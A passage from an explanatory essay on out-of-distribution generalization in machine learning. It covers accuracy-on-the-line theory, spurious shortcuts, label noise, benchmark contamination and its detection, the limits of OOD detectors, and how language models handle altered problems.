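In the theory, the correct answer y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input is y times a fixed list of numbers μ, plus normally distributed noise of size σ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies the input by a list of weights θ and checks whether the total is positive. If we scale θ to have length 1, the total averages θ·μ for one class and −θ·μ for the other, with a spread of σ. The classifier's accuracy on the training distribution P is then Φ(θ·μ/σ), so

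Φ⁻¹(acc_P) = θ·μ/σ.

Now suppose that under the new distribution Q, μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the noise becomes γσ. The same calculation gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_Q) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_P) + β(θ·Δ)/(γσ).

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second depends on how closely the classifier's weights align with Δ. In high dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. With 100,000 dimensions, θ·Δ is typically about 0.003, so every classifier lies very close to the line. If the slope is 0.7, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy on familiar data should score 91.9% on the new data, and one with 84.1% should score 75.8%.

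The theory covers only very simple data and linear classifiers, although nearest-neighbour methods and random forests followed the same line in a simulation. The theory also requires the noise to keep its shape, which is why noise that matched the photographs fit better.

More importantly, it assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers have learned. Miller and colleagues point out that an adversary who knows the models can choose Δ so that the line disappears. But a shift can match what the models have learned even without an adversary. When a clinic uses rulers differently from the hospital that supplied the training images, the data shift in a direction that all the skin classifiers have learned to use.

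### When the shortcut still works

Suppose that several skin classifiers each add up two scores, one for the lesion and one for rulers and other marks around it. At the training hospital, both scores average +1 for malignant lesions and −1 for benign ones, and they vary independently around those averages with a standard deviation of 1. At a second hospital, poorer photographs shrink both averages to 0.7. At a third, staff use rulers mainly on harmless lesions, so the average score for the marks changes sign. The formula above gives these accuracies:

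| Weight on marks, relative to lesion | Training hospital | Second hospital | Third hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 76% | 84% |
| One third | 90% | 81% | 74% |
| Equal | 92% | 84% | 50% |

The models' accuracies at the first two hospitals lie exactly on a line when plotted against each other. The model that relies most on the marks is the most accurate at both of these hospitals and the least accurate at the third, where the ranking reverses.

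A correlation across models only compares the models with one another. It shows that whatever makes one model better than another on familiar data also helps on the new data, but that could be a shortcut that works on both. A shortcut that all the models use equally wouldn't show up in the correlation. So even a perfect correlation is no evidence that any of the models has learned what cancer looks like.

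Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) used this to criticise the standard tests in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and showed that the line disappears when these conditions hold. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one such condition is that the link between the non-causal features and the answer must reverse or become much noisier in the new data. Most of the leading test sets that Salaudeen and colleagues examined still showed the line, so they consider those sets unsuitable for detecting reliance on spurious features.

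One recommendation is to look for natural events that break correlations, such as a pandemic. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs that had picked up on chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A suitable test would matter here because the model could miss the patients who still need a tube.

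The line can still be useful despite this criticism. If people will use a model in places like the second hospital, choosing the model that is most accurate on familiar data is the right decision, even if it relies on a shortcut. The absence of a line also doesn't prove that a test is good at exposing shortcuts, since the scatter in Camelyon17 may partly reflect a shortage of independent examples.

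### Subsets where the order reverses

Even when models' accuracies on familiar and unfamiliar data are strongly correlated, the unfamiliar data may contain many examples on which the models that do better on familiar data do worse. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each of several tasks. They searched the unfamiliar test data for a subset on which accuracy was as negatively correlated as possible with accuracy on familiar data.

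For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set but −0.60 over a subset containing 55,000 of the 71,433 images. In a test of detecting toxic online comments, the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 made up almost half the data. In a task where models recognised objects in sketches, the largest such subset was only 6% of the data.

Searching through enough subsets might turn up one with a negative correlation by chance, so the researchers also measured the correlation on models they hadn't used in the search. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images most models got wrong had a correlation close to zero. So the reversal isn't specific to the models used in the search, and image difficulty alone doesn't explain it.

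The X-ray models that did better overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest or with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. A shortcut could explain this, but the paper doesn't identify one.

A correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost. Suppose that for every ten points a model gains on familiar data, it loses one point on 77% of the new images and gains 20 on the rest. Its overall accuracy on the new data rises by almost four points, and few people would call the one-point loss a serious failure. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the model that is best on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data (Jarvis, 2026, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*). That range matches the sizes of the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3, which is so weak that that model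 would often not be the worst on such a subset.

### Wrong labels

Mistakes in the training labels can reverse the trend over a whole test set. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five, using images where the digit's colour was also a clue. They mislabelled some of the training images and trained the networks until they had memorised every label. The test images were labelled correctly, and colour was a weaker clue in them. Networks that did better on familiar data also did better on the test images when few training labels were wrong, but did worse on them when many were.

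The correlation also reversed among more than 400 networks trained on satellite images, in which the region was a misleading clue to what the image showed. The researchers corrupted each label with a probability of 0.5, a far higher rate than in most real datasets. The correlation was positive without wrong labels, and weaker but still positive when training stopped before the networks had memorised the wrong labels. In these experiments, the reversal required both the wrong labels and the misleading feature.

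To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use details that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose a classifier gives a weight of 0.01 to each of 1,000 irrelevant features, which normally vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Together they change its output by about 0.01 × √1,000, or 0.3. If the output for a typical image is 2 above the threshold, a change of that size leaves the answer correct. But if a shift in the data moves every feature by 0.5 in the direction that lowers the output, the output falls by 5 and the answer is wrong.

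Sanyal and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for linear classifiers. The chance of an error approaches 100% as the number of irrelevant features grows, provided that the classifier's weights on those features are not too small and the shift pushes against them on balance. If the shift were unrelated to the weights, most of the changes would cancel out. In their simulations, more training data raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on the shifted data. When a fixed share of labels is wrong, a larger data set contains more wrong labels to memorise.

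Lu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization*, report a milder effect when a quarter of the labels were wrong. As training continued, accuracy on familiar data stayed the same while accuracy on pictures in a new style gradually fell.

### Effective robustness

Where there is a line, one can ask whether a model does better on unfamiliar data than its accuracy on familiar data would predict. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call this effective robustness. It is a model's height above the line,

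acc_Q(f) − L(acc_P(f)),

where L gives the accuracy that the line predicts. A model that scores 80% on the original ImageNet test should score 68.6% on the new one. If it scores 72%, its effective robustness is 3.4 points. A model that scores 85% and 74% is more accurate on both tests, but has an effective robustness of about zero.

High effective robustness doesn't always mean a model is better. Miller and colleagues observe that a model can get above the line by sometimes answering at random. The best CIFAR-10 model scored 98.4% on the old test and 95.5% on the new one, about two points above the line. If it guessed on a random tenth of the pictures, its scores would fall to about 89.6% and 87.0%. The line predicts only 78.7% on the new test for such a model, so its effective robustness would rise to about eight points.

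It has been hard to find useful ways to make models more accurate on unfamiliar data than their accuracy on familiar data predicts. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise, often gave little or no robustness to naturally occurring shifts. Miller and colleagues thought more varied pretraining data was promising, with the image-and-text model CLIP as an example.

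Model size alone doesn't seem to improve accuracy on unfamiliar data. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on images that change gradually, larger models lost less accuracy. But within one family of models, the larger models' greater accuracy on familiar images accounted for this advantage. Once the researchers controlled for it, size was weakly associated with lower accuracy on the altered images (a correlation of −0.36).

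### Does robustness carry over between tests?

Boglioni and colleagues applied a similar idea to the language models described earlier, which they had fine-tuned on SNLI or MNLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model's scores on two unfamiliar tests might rise together during training only because the model is getting better at the task, so we would learn little from a plain correlation between the scores.

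To remove this effect, the researchers fitted a curve f_d that predicts the score on each unfamiliar test d from the score on the familiar one. They then calculated how far the actual score at each point t in training was from the prediction:

e_d(t) = s_d(t) − f_d(s_familiar(t)).

If a model's SNLI score predicts accuracies of 70% on one test and 60% on another, and the model gets 73% and 58%, the residuals are +3 and −2 percentage points. The partial correlation between two tests is the correlation between their residuals over the course of training.

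These correlations varied in sign from model to model, were no stronger in larger models, and did not depend much on whether the training data were SNLI or MNLI. The largest models' final scores also suggest that accuracy on one unfamiliar test may be a poor guide to accuracy on another. After training on SNLI, OPT 30B scored 96.1% on familiar data and OLMo2 32B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 98.0%. OPT scored 16 points higher than OLMo2 on SciTail (76.8% to 60.7%) but 20 points lower on PAWS (49.7% to 69.6%), where guessing gives 50%.

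Some of the inconsistency may be noise. OPT scored close to 50% on three of the seven tests throughout, so its small fluctuations there probably had little to do with ability and wouldn't correlate with anything. OLMo2 scored well above 50% on most of the tests, so its results are harder to attribute to noise.

A more direct approach is to measure how much a model relies on a particular shortcut. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, did this for question-answering models because they doubted that scores on unfamiliar data reveal such reliance. One shortcut is to answer a "who" question with the first person the passage mentions. Another is to pick words in the passage that are near words from the question. They measured reliance by how much accuracy drops on questions where the shortcut doesn't work, which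 is only possible for shortcuts someone has already thought of.

### Choosing a model without the new data

Developers usually have to choose a model before they have labelled data from the setting where people will use it. If models' accuracy on unfamiliar data rises linearly with their accuracy on familiar data, developers can pick the model that is most accurate on familiar data. Otherwise, it is unclear how they should choose.

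Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that a method for improving out-of-distribution performance is incomplete unless it comes with a way of making this choice. Earlier comparisons had made the choice in different ways, so their results were hard to compare. The two researchers built DomainBed, a set of seven image collections that each contain several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. A model trains on some domains and faces another. They compared nine methods and three ways of choosing between trained models:

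- by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains
- by accuracy on a whole training domain, leaving out each one in turn
- by accuracy on the test domain itself, which a developer would not normally have.

When all the methods were implemented carefully, ordinary training did as well as the best specialised methods across all the collections. The specialised methods may simply not work. But Salaudeen and colleagues' criticism suggests that using spurious correlations doesn't lower a model's accuracy on most of these collections, so avoiding them can do little to improve it.

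Coloured digits are an exception, and they show why the choice is difficult. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes three domains, two in which colour is a good guide to the label and one in which the link is reversed. Standard methods did well when tested on either of the first two and badly on the third. A developer who held out one of the training domains for testing would not have discovered this failure, because colour is a good guide there too. Adding another domain with the usual link did not help, but adding one with a reversed link greatly narrowed the gap.

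*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that, among versions of a network from different stages of training, those with high accuracy on held-out images from the training domains did not do well on the test domain. This was probably because the held-out images contained the same spurious correlation as the training images.

In *OOD-Chameleon*, Jiang and Teney try to use a data set's characteristics to predict which training method will work best, without first training any models on it. Their selector picked high-performing methods for shifts and data sets that were absent from its training, in both images and text. It learns from examples where the best method is known, so its choices may not be reliable for very different kinds of shift.

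Even a carefully hidden test domain may not be new to the model. Most DomainBed experiments start with a network pretrained on labelled photographs, which can reveal information about the test domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends training from scratch or pretraining without labels, and using several test domains instead of one. Newer methods often start with networks pretrained on huge web datasets. Their scores are much higher, but according to *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, it is unclear whether the gains come from better methods or better pretraining.

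## How can anyone tell what is unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet?

The researchers who worked with taxi routes and coloured digits had built the training data themselves, so they knew what it left out. For most large language models, nobody outside the company that trained the model knows this, and even the developers would struggle to list the kinds of question missing from trillions of words. The term "out-of-distribution" also has several meanings, so people who agree about the facts can still disagree about whether a test was new.

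### Four kinds of unfamiliar data

Taken literally, "out of distribution" covers any difference between two distributions. Data from a hospital where 12% of lesions are malignant would then be out of distribution for a model trained on data where the share was 11%, and so would the easier half of the model's own training photographs. Farquhar and Gal (2022) criticise this definition in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*. They worry that researchers will mistake progress in limited cases for progress on unfamiliar data in general.

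They distinguish four types of out-of-distribution data. For a classifier of skin photographs, examples might be:

- transformed distributions: the hospital's own photographs after someone has blurred or darkened them
- related distributions: photographs from another hospital, with different patients and cameras
- complement distributions: things the training distribution leaves out, such as pictures of burns or cats
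- synthetic distributions: artificial images of lesions from an image generator.

A good mole classifier should still find the correct diagnosis when a photo is blurred, but it should decline to answer when the photo shows a cat, because no diagnosis would be correct. A method that improves accuracy on blurred photos may not help the classifier recognise when to decline.

### Inside and outside the training data

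Geometry might offer a way to tell whether an input is new to a model. A digital photograph is a list of numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them all and has no dents or holes. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. By a common definition, a model interpolates when a new point lies inside the convex hull of its training data and extrapolates when the point lies outside it. People often assume that models interpolate well and extrapolate badly.

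*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that this assumption is wrong, because in more than about 100 dimensions almost every new point lies outside the hull. The paper cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, the hull of N points almost certainly contains a new point if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certainly doesn't if N is below it. For d = 100, the threshold is about 11 trillion points. A small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers, and the threshold for that many dimensions has more than 450 digits.

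Real images aren't spread evenly through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also checked ordinary test sets. They took the internal features of a network trained on ImageNet and counted how many ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share fell from 90% with ten randomly chosen features to 26% with 20 and 1% with 30, even though the test and training images came from the same distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) similarly notes that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when the distribution hasn't shifted.

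Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that a network's internal activity occupies only a few dimensions. He used a second network to compress the activity of the last hidden layer into those dimensions, and most test images then lay inside the convex hull of the training images. But he concluded that being inside the hull does not seem to be the relevant criterion.

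Averaging two photographs of moles pixel by pixel produces an image that lies inside the hull but looks like a double exposure, unlike any photograph in the collection. The earlier example with a hole in the middle of the training data also tested models on points inside the hull. But an ordinary new photograph from the same hospital almost certainly lies outside it. It is more useful to ask whether the training data contain examples similar to the new input in the respects that determine the answer, though this depends on the task and on how the model represents its inputs.

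### Leaving out an element

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, examined this question in over 700 tests. Their models predicted properties of crystalline materials, mainly formation energy, which indicates how stable a compound is. For each test, they removed one group of materials from the training data and tested the model on it. The group might be every material containing magnesium, every material with an element from one row of the periodic table, or every crystal with a certain symmetry.

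Most of these tests were easy. When the researchers left out one element at a time from a database of 146,000 materials, their best network reached an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the tests. XGBoost, a much simpler method based on decision trees, did so in 68%. Hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen were exceptions, and the R² for hydrogen and fluorine was below zero, which is worse than always predicting the average. The network overestimated the energies of oxygen compounds fairly consistently, but its predictions still had a correlation of 0.9 with the true values, so it could rank the compounds.

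To explain the pattern, the team distinguished two senses of "out of distribution". A test set is statistically out of distribution if some attribute is distributed differently than in the training set. Every test set met this definition. A test set is representationally out of distribution if its materials lie outside the region that the training materials occupy in the model's representation. The researchers compressed each representation into a two-dimensional map and measured how densely the training data covered the area around each test material.

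| Left out of training | Share of test materials in well-covered areas |
|---|---|
| Materials with an element from the fifth row | 93% |
| Materials with five or more elements | 92% |
| Materials containing magnesium | 76% |
| Materials containing oxygen | 13% |

These figures suggest that models succeeded on materials with five or more elements because materials with fewer elements had already covered nearly all of the relevant region. Other researchers had presented this success as an emergent ability of large networks. In the oxygen test, R² was above 0.9 for the few materials in well-covered areas and close to zero for the rest.

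How a model represents its inputs affects what is new to it. Most models were given each element as a set of properties, such as its place in the periodic table and how strongly it attracts electrons, so an element missing from training still resembled its neighbours. A language model given descriptions of the crystals represented each element's name as a separate token, with no built-in similarity to any other. It did well on familiar materials but was the worst model in most of the tests where an element was left out of training.

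More training data helped only on the easy tests. For materials with five or more elements, the error fell steadily as the training set grew. With fluorine left out of the training data, going from 100 to 100,000 examples made already bad predictions worse. With hydrogen left out, the error rose fivefold between 10,000 and a million examples in the largest database, as the model increasingly overestimated the energies. Someone who tested only the easy cases would have concluded that more training data solves the problem.

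The two-dimensional maps are a weak point in this account. Balestriero and colleagues tried eight popular methods of compressing data into two dimensions, though not the one used here, on points that each lay outside the hull of the others. The pictures made many of the points look surrounded by the others. The materials maps may likewise exaggerate how much the training data covered. They are still informative, because average errors were lower where the training data were denser, though density was a poor guide to the error on any single material. The success of simple decision trees is separate evidence that many of the tests were not very demanding.

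### CLIP without drawings

CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text, became well known for recognising objects in sketches and paintings as well as in photographs. Networks trained on ImageNet's photographs had done much worse. But CLIP learned from images collected across the web, which include many sketches and paintings.

An earlier study removed training images that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) points out that about 11 million other renditions, such as drawings and paintings, remained in the training data. It distinguishes sample contamination, where the training data contain copies or near-copies of test items, from domain contamination, where they contain different items of the same kind.

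The team labelled 19,000 web images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions. They set the classifiers to be very strict, discarding anything doubtful, and ended up with 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They then trained new CLIP models from scratch on different mixtures and tested them on collections from which they had removed misfiled images:

| Training data (57 million images each) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
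|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on them fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed, so the photographs-only model was not just a worse model in general. Much of CLIP's apparent generalisation to renditions therefore came from having seen renditions in training. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, which is some reason to expect a similar loss at larger scales.

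However, 17.8% is far better than guessing among hundreds of categories. Models that had seen more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them, so some of what they learned from photographs carried over to renditions.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, found that variety in the training data can help with a style that is completely absent from it. They trained CLIP models mainly on photographs, added images in other styles, and tested the models on sketches of certain categories:

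| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Four other styles | 30.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of other categories | 28.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of all categories | 44.3% |

The four other styles, which included clip art and paintings, closed a little under half of the gap between a model trained on photographs alone and one that had seen the right sketches. This is compatible with the earlier result because Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed every style except photographs. But when Kempf and colleagues left out "quickdraw" images, which are very rough doodles, no mixture of other styles helped much.

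Surprisingly, training on sketches of other categories slightly reduced accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut. A model that has seen sketches of cats but not of dogs may learn that a sketch always shows one of the categories it has already seen sketched. To test this, they replaced those sketches with sketches of things that were not possible answers in the test, and accuracy rose to 36.9%. So seeing part of a new kind of data can make a model better or worse at the rest, depending on which part it sees.

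### How test questions get into training data

Retraining a large language model is rarely an option, so outsiders have to find out what its training data contained. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, checked the main models of 30 developers, using information available by September 2024. Only nine developers allowed any meaningful check of whether the training data contained the test questions. Four had released their training data, and five had published figures on the overlap. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, found that none of the top ten models in one public ranking in October 2024 had disclosed training data.

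Test questions can enter the training data in several ways. People post tests on public websites, where developers' programs collect them. Many tests are built from text that was already public, such as Wikipedia articles. And when researchers send a test to a model over the internet, the developer may store the questions and train a later model on them, so a test that was new to one model may not be new to the next.

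Zhang and colleagues mention that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten programming-contest problems from before 2021 but none of the more recent ones, although OpenAI had reported no contamination. The newer problems might have been harder, but a fall from 100% to zero is difficult to explain that way.

Exact copies of test questions are the simplest case. A search for matching text will usually miss what Fu and colleagues call indirect contamination, where someone has translated a question, changed its numbers or explained its solution on a forum in different words. Synthetic training data are a further difficulty, because a developer could ask one model to write 100,000 problems in the style of a well-known mathematics test and then train another model on them. The test would then be close to in distribution, though none of the problems need match a test question even loosely. In the CLIP study's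 terms, this is a great deal of domain contamination with no sample contamination.

When a model works as an agent, test answers can leak through what it looks up during the test or through the software that connects it to its tools, as well as through training, according to *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026). In the paper's comparison, agents did better on benchmark tasks than on matched tasks from elsewhere, but the differences were too uncertain to support a conclusion. Even a clear difference would not have shown that training was the cause.

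### Detecting contamination from the outside

Researchers have many methods for inferring from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular test. Most rely on the idea that a model assigns higher probabilities to text it has seen. Fu and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on the subject and tested three of the assumptions behind the methods. For text from the main stage of training, detectors based on these assumptions did little better than guessing. Fu and colleagues suggest that models mostly learn general features of their data rather than memorise individual items. If so, some undetected contamination may have little effect on scores.

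Small signals may still be detectable when added up over a whole test. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) evaluated three such methods on 25 models. For most of these models, the training data was known well enough to check the methods' answers. The methods were right in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%.

To test whether a model was trained on a set of questions, LLM Dataset Inference compares them with similar questions that were definitely not in its training data. It worked well when the two sets came from the same distribution. But auditors usually have to compare a benchmark's published training questions with its test questions, and these may differ in difficulty or style. The method falsely indicated that the open model OLMo 2 had been trained on two benchmarks, probably because it detected a distribution shift between each benchmark's two sets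 of questions.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference avoids the need for unseen questions by having another model write imitations. When that model had only 2,000 texts to learn from, about the size of a benchmark, its imitations were so poor that a simple classifier could tell them from the originals without using the audited model. When Zarzecki and colleagues used imitations from a generator trained on far more text, they got 23 of 32 verdicts right, up from 12.

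The third method, CoDeC, shows the model another example from the same dataset before each question. The extra example usually makes a model more confident about unfamiliar material, but it may not help, or may even distract, if the model has already learned the dataset. CoDeC's scores broadly separated the sources of a model's main training data from benchmarks used only for evaluation. When a model had been trained on only half of a dataset, the two halves got almost the same score, so CoDeC could not identify the half used in training.

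The overall figure of 60% is hard to interpret because it depends on how many of the cases involved real contamination. In the experiment on OLMo 2, only three of the 18 cases did. Someone who always answered "not trained on this" would have been right 15 times, compared with 12, 13 and 9 for the three methods. They would also have missed all three contaminated cases, so the number of correct verdicts is a poor measure of a detector's usefulness.

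An audit that finds nothing may simply have been too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, worked out how weak. Suppose that a detector gives each question a score, and let e be the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations of the unseen scores. If an audit uses m questions, accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and should have an 80% chance of detecting contamination, the smallest share of seen questions it can detect is roughly

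α ≈ 2.49 / (e√m).

With e = 0.5 and 1,000 questions, this is about 16%. If the model had trained on 100 of the questions, the audit would miss it about half the time. Detecting a share of 5% would take nearly 10,000 questions, more than many benchmarks contain. And if seen and unseen questions get the same scores on average, e is zero and no number of questions is enough. (These figures are approximate. The formula proved unreliable when it recommended small audits, failing in all nine cases where Shihab and colleagues could properly check it.)

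In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on data deliberately contaminated with four copies of each test item. Exact copies left the strongest trace, paraphrases a weaker one, and versions with scrambled word order the weakest. Detection therefore works best on exact copies, which are also the easiest to find by searching the training data.

### Why detectors of unfamiliar inputs don't solve the problem

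Other methods are designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs as they arrive, so that a system can decline to answer or call for help. If these methods worked, they could also show which test questions were new to a model. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual methods measure something other than unfamiliarity.

Some detectors judge how unfamiliar an input is by measuring how far the model's internal features for it are from those for the training data. But a classifier learns only the features that help it separate its own categories. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so the dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats'. The detector's AUC (here, the chance that it rates a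 random dog as stranger than a random image from the training categories) was 0.54, while guessing gives 0.5.

Other detectors measure how uncertain a model is about its answer. But a model may be uncertain about a familiar photograph because it shows both a desk and a chair, while an unfamiliar object can fit one of the model's categories very well. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs might label an aeroplane a dog with high confidence because the aeroplane has some feature that usually separates dogs from cats.

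One common method is to train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Disagreement measures uncertainty about which model is right, and that uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as unfamiliar. In the earlier two-feature example, models that started from the same weights would never have disagreed.

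Training on more data makes unfamiliar inputs easier to detect, but only slowly. A classifier trained specifically to separate familiar from unfamiliar images still made errors on a difficult test, even using features from a very large image network pretrained on internet-scale data. No detector that uses the same features could avoid these errors.

A generative model estimates how probable each input is, but an input's probability under the familiar distribution doesn't show whether it is more likely to have come from another one. Suppose that familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values 1 and −1 are equally probable under the familiar distribution, but the odds that a value came from the unfamiliar one are about 55 times higher for 1 than for −1.

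High-dimensional data make probabilities even harder to interpret. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) warns against confusing a lack of samples with a low probability density. In a bell-shaped distribution with 1,000 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie in a thin shell about 32 standard deviations from it. An input at the centre would be unlike anything in the training data, yet a density model would assign it the highest density of any input.

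A more basic limit is that a detector examining one input at a time will miss a pure correlation shift, the kind of shift that best exposes shortcuts. At a clinic that uses rulers mainly for harmless moles, for example, a photograph of a mole beside a ruler looks like many photographs from the training hospital. Only the link between rulers and cancer has changed, and no one can tell that from a single photograph.

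Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, looked for signs of unfamiliarity inside language models. Because it is hard to say what is new to a large model, they first trained a small one on children's stories without spelling mistakes, so that any typo would be new to it. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity down into separate features, and counted how many features were active. When every word contained a typo, the count rose by nearly 30%. The count also rose, and accuracy fell, when they put typos into questions for Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model from Meta. But Llama's training data surely contained plenty of typos, so the rise there may reflect difficult or messy text rather than new text.

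*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has a similar weakness. It argues that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar is poorly defined for models that combine vision and language, because their training data are secret and there is no fixed list of possible categories. It therefore uses a proxy, selecting objects that networks like CLIP match poorly to the picture, such as things in the background or in unusual forms, and people then check the selection. Current models do markedly worse on these objects. But a background object may be hard to recognise even if similar ones were common in training, so the drop is better evidence that the objects are difficult than that they are unfamiliar.

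### Controlling the data or the test

If neither kind of detector is reliable, the alternative is to control what goes into the training data or the test. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that transparent records of training data remain the most reliable basis for claims about contamination. Anyone can search an open corpus for a test question, paraphrases of it and other material of the same kind. The search is laborious, and Zhang and colleagues note that overlap is difficult to measure even with full access. Data from later stages of training also has to be open, because a developer could otherwise publish a clean web corpus without disclosing that the model was also trained on 100,000 synthetic test problems.

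Deliberately leaving something out of the training data gives the strongest evidence, as the CLIP and typo experiments show, because researchers decide what is new to the model and can compare it with a model that saw the missing material. But each question requires a new training run. Only a few companies could afford this at the scale of a leading language model, so most such experiments will use smaller models, and we have to judge whether the results carry over to larger ones. Researchers also need a reliable way to recognise what to leave out. That was feasible for drawings, but it would be much harder for something like "reasoning about cause and effect", which occurs throughout ordinary text.

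Private tests are cheaper and work with any model. If nobody has published the questions, they are much less likely to be in the training data. But outsiders have to trust whoever holds the test, since they can't check the questions for mistakes. The questions also become less private with use, because each evaluation of a company's model may pass them to the company.

A model can't have seen questions written after its training ended, provided that the end date covers every stage of training and the model can't look up the answers. These questions work only until developers train the next model, so some tests add new ones at regular intervals, which costs money and makes scores from different years hard to compare. New questions may also be based on older material that the model was trained on.

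Some test makers include a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find the test in their training data and remove it. This works only if developers cooperate and nobody has copied the questions without the string.

Private and newly written tests can show that the particular questions are new, but not that they are new in kind. A fresh algebra problem may be solvable by a method that appears thousands of times in the training data. If a model does badly on a fair test, the possibility that it had seen similar questions makes the failure more telling, because they should have helped. But we can't tell how much a good result depends on similar examples in the training data unless someone can examine that data.

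## How do current language models do on altered and new problems?

Researchers who can't examine a language model's training data can still try to test it on new problems. They can change a familiar problem so that the memorised answer becomes wrong, invent tasks unlike anything people normally write about, or ask questions that nobody could have answered before the model's training ended. Older models often failed such tests. The leading models of late 2026 pass many of them, so the debate is now largely about what passing shows.

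### Changing a familiar problem

In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 = 89. In base nine, which has no digit 9 and carries at nine instead of ten, the same sum comes to 100. Someone who knows why we carry can work this out, but someone who has only memorised sums will probably say 89.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues made changes like this to 11 tasks and tested GPT-4 and other models. For example, they rotated the points of the compass and swapped the starting squares of knights and bishops in chess. They also used simple questions to check whether each model understood the new conditions. GPT-4 usually did, but it still performed substantially worse than on the normal versions, as did the other models.

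The models did worse on the changed tasks than on the familiar versions, but they mostly still beat chance, so they had some of the ability being tested. People also make more mistakes in base nine than in base ten, because they have never practised it. The models' lower scores therefore show that their skill depended partly on the familiar version, but don't show that they had only memorised answers.

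*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by researchers at Apple, made smaller changes. They turned 100 school word problems from GSM8K, a well-known collection, into templates so that a program could fill in new names and numbers. Accuracy varied from one set of numbers to another and was generally lower than on the original problems. Some of this variation could be due to chance, because each version of the test had only 100 questions. At 90% accuracy, chance could move a score by about three percentage points.

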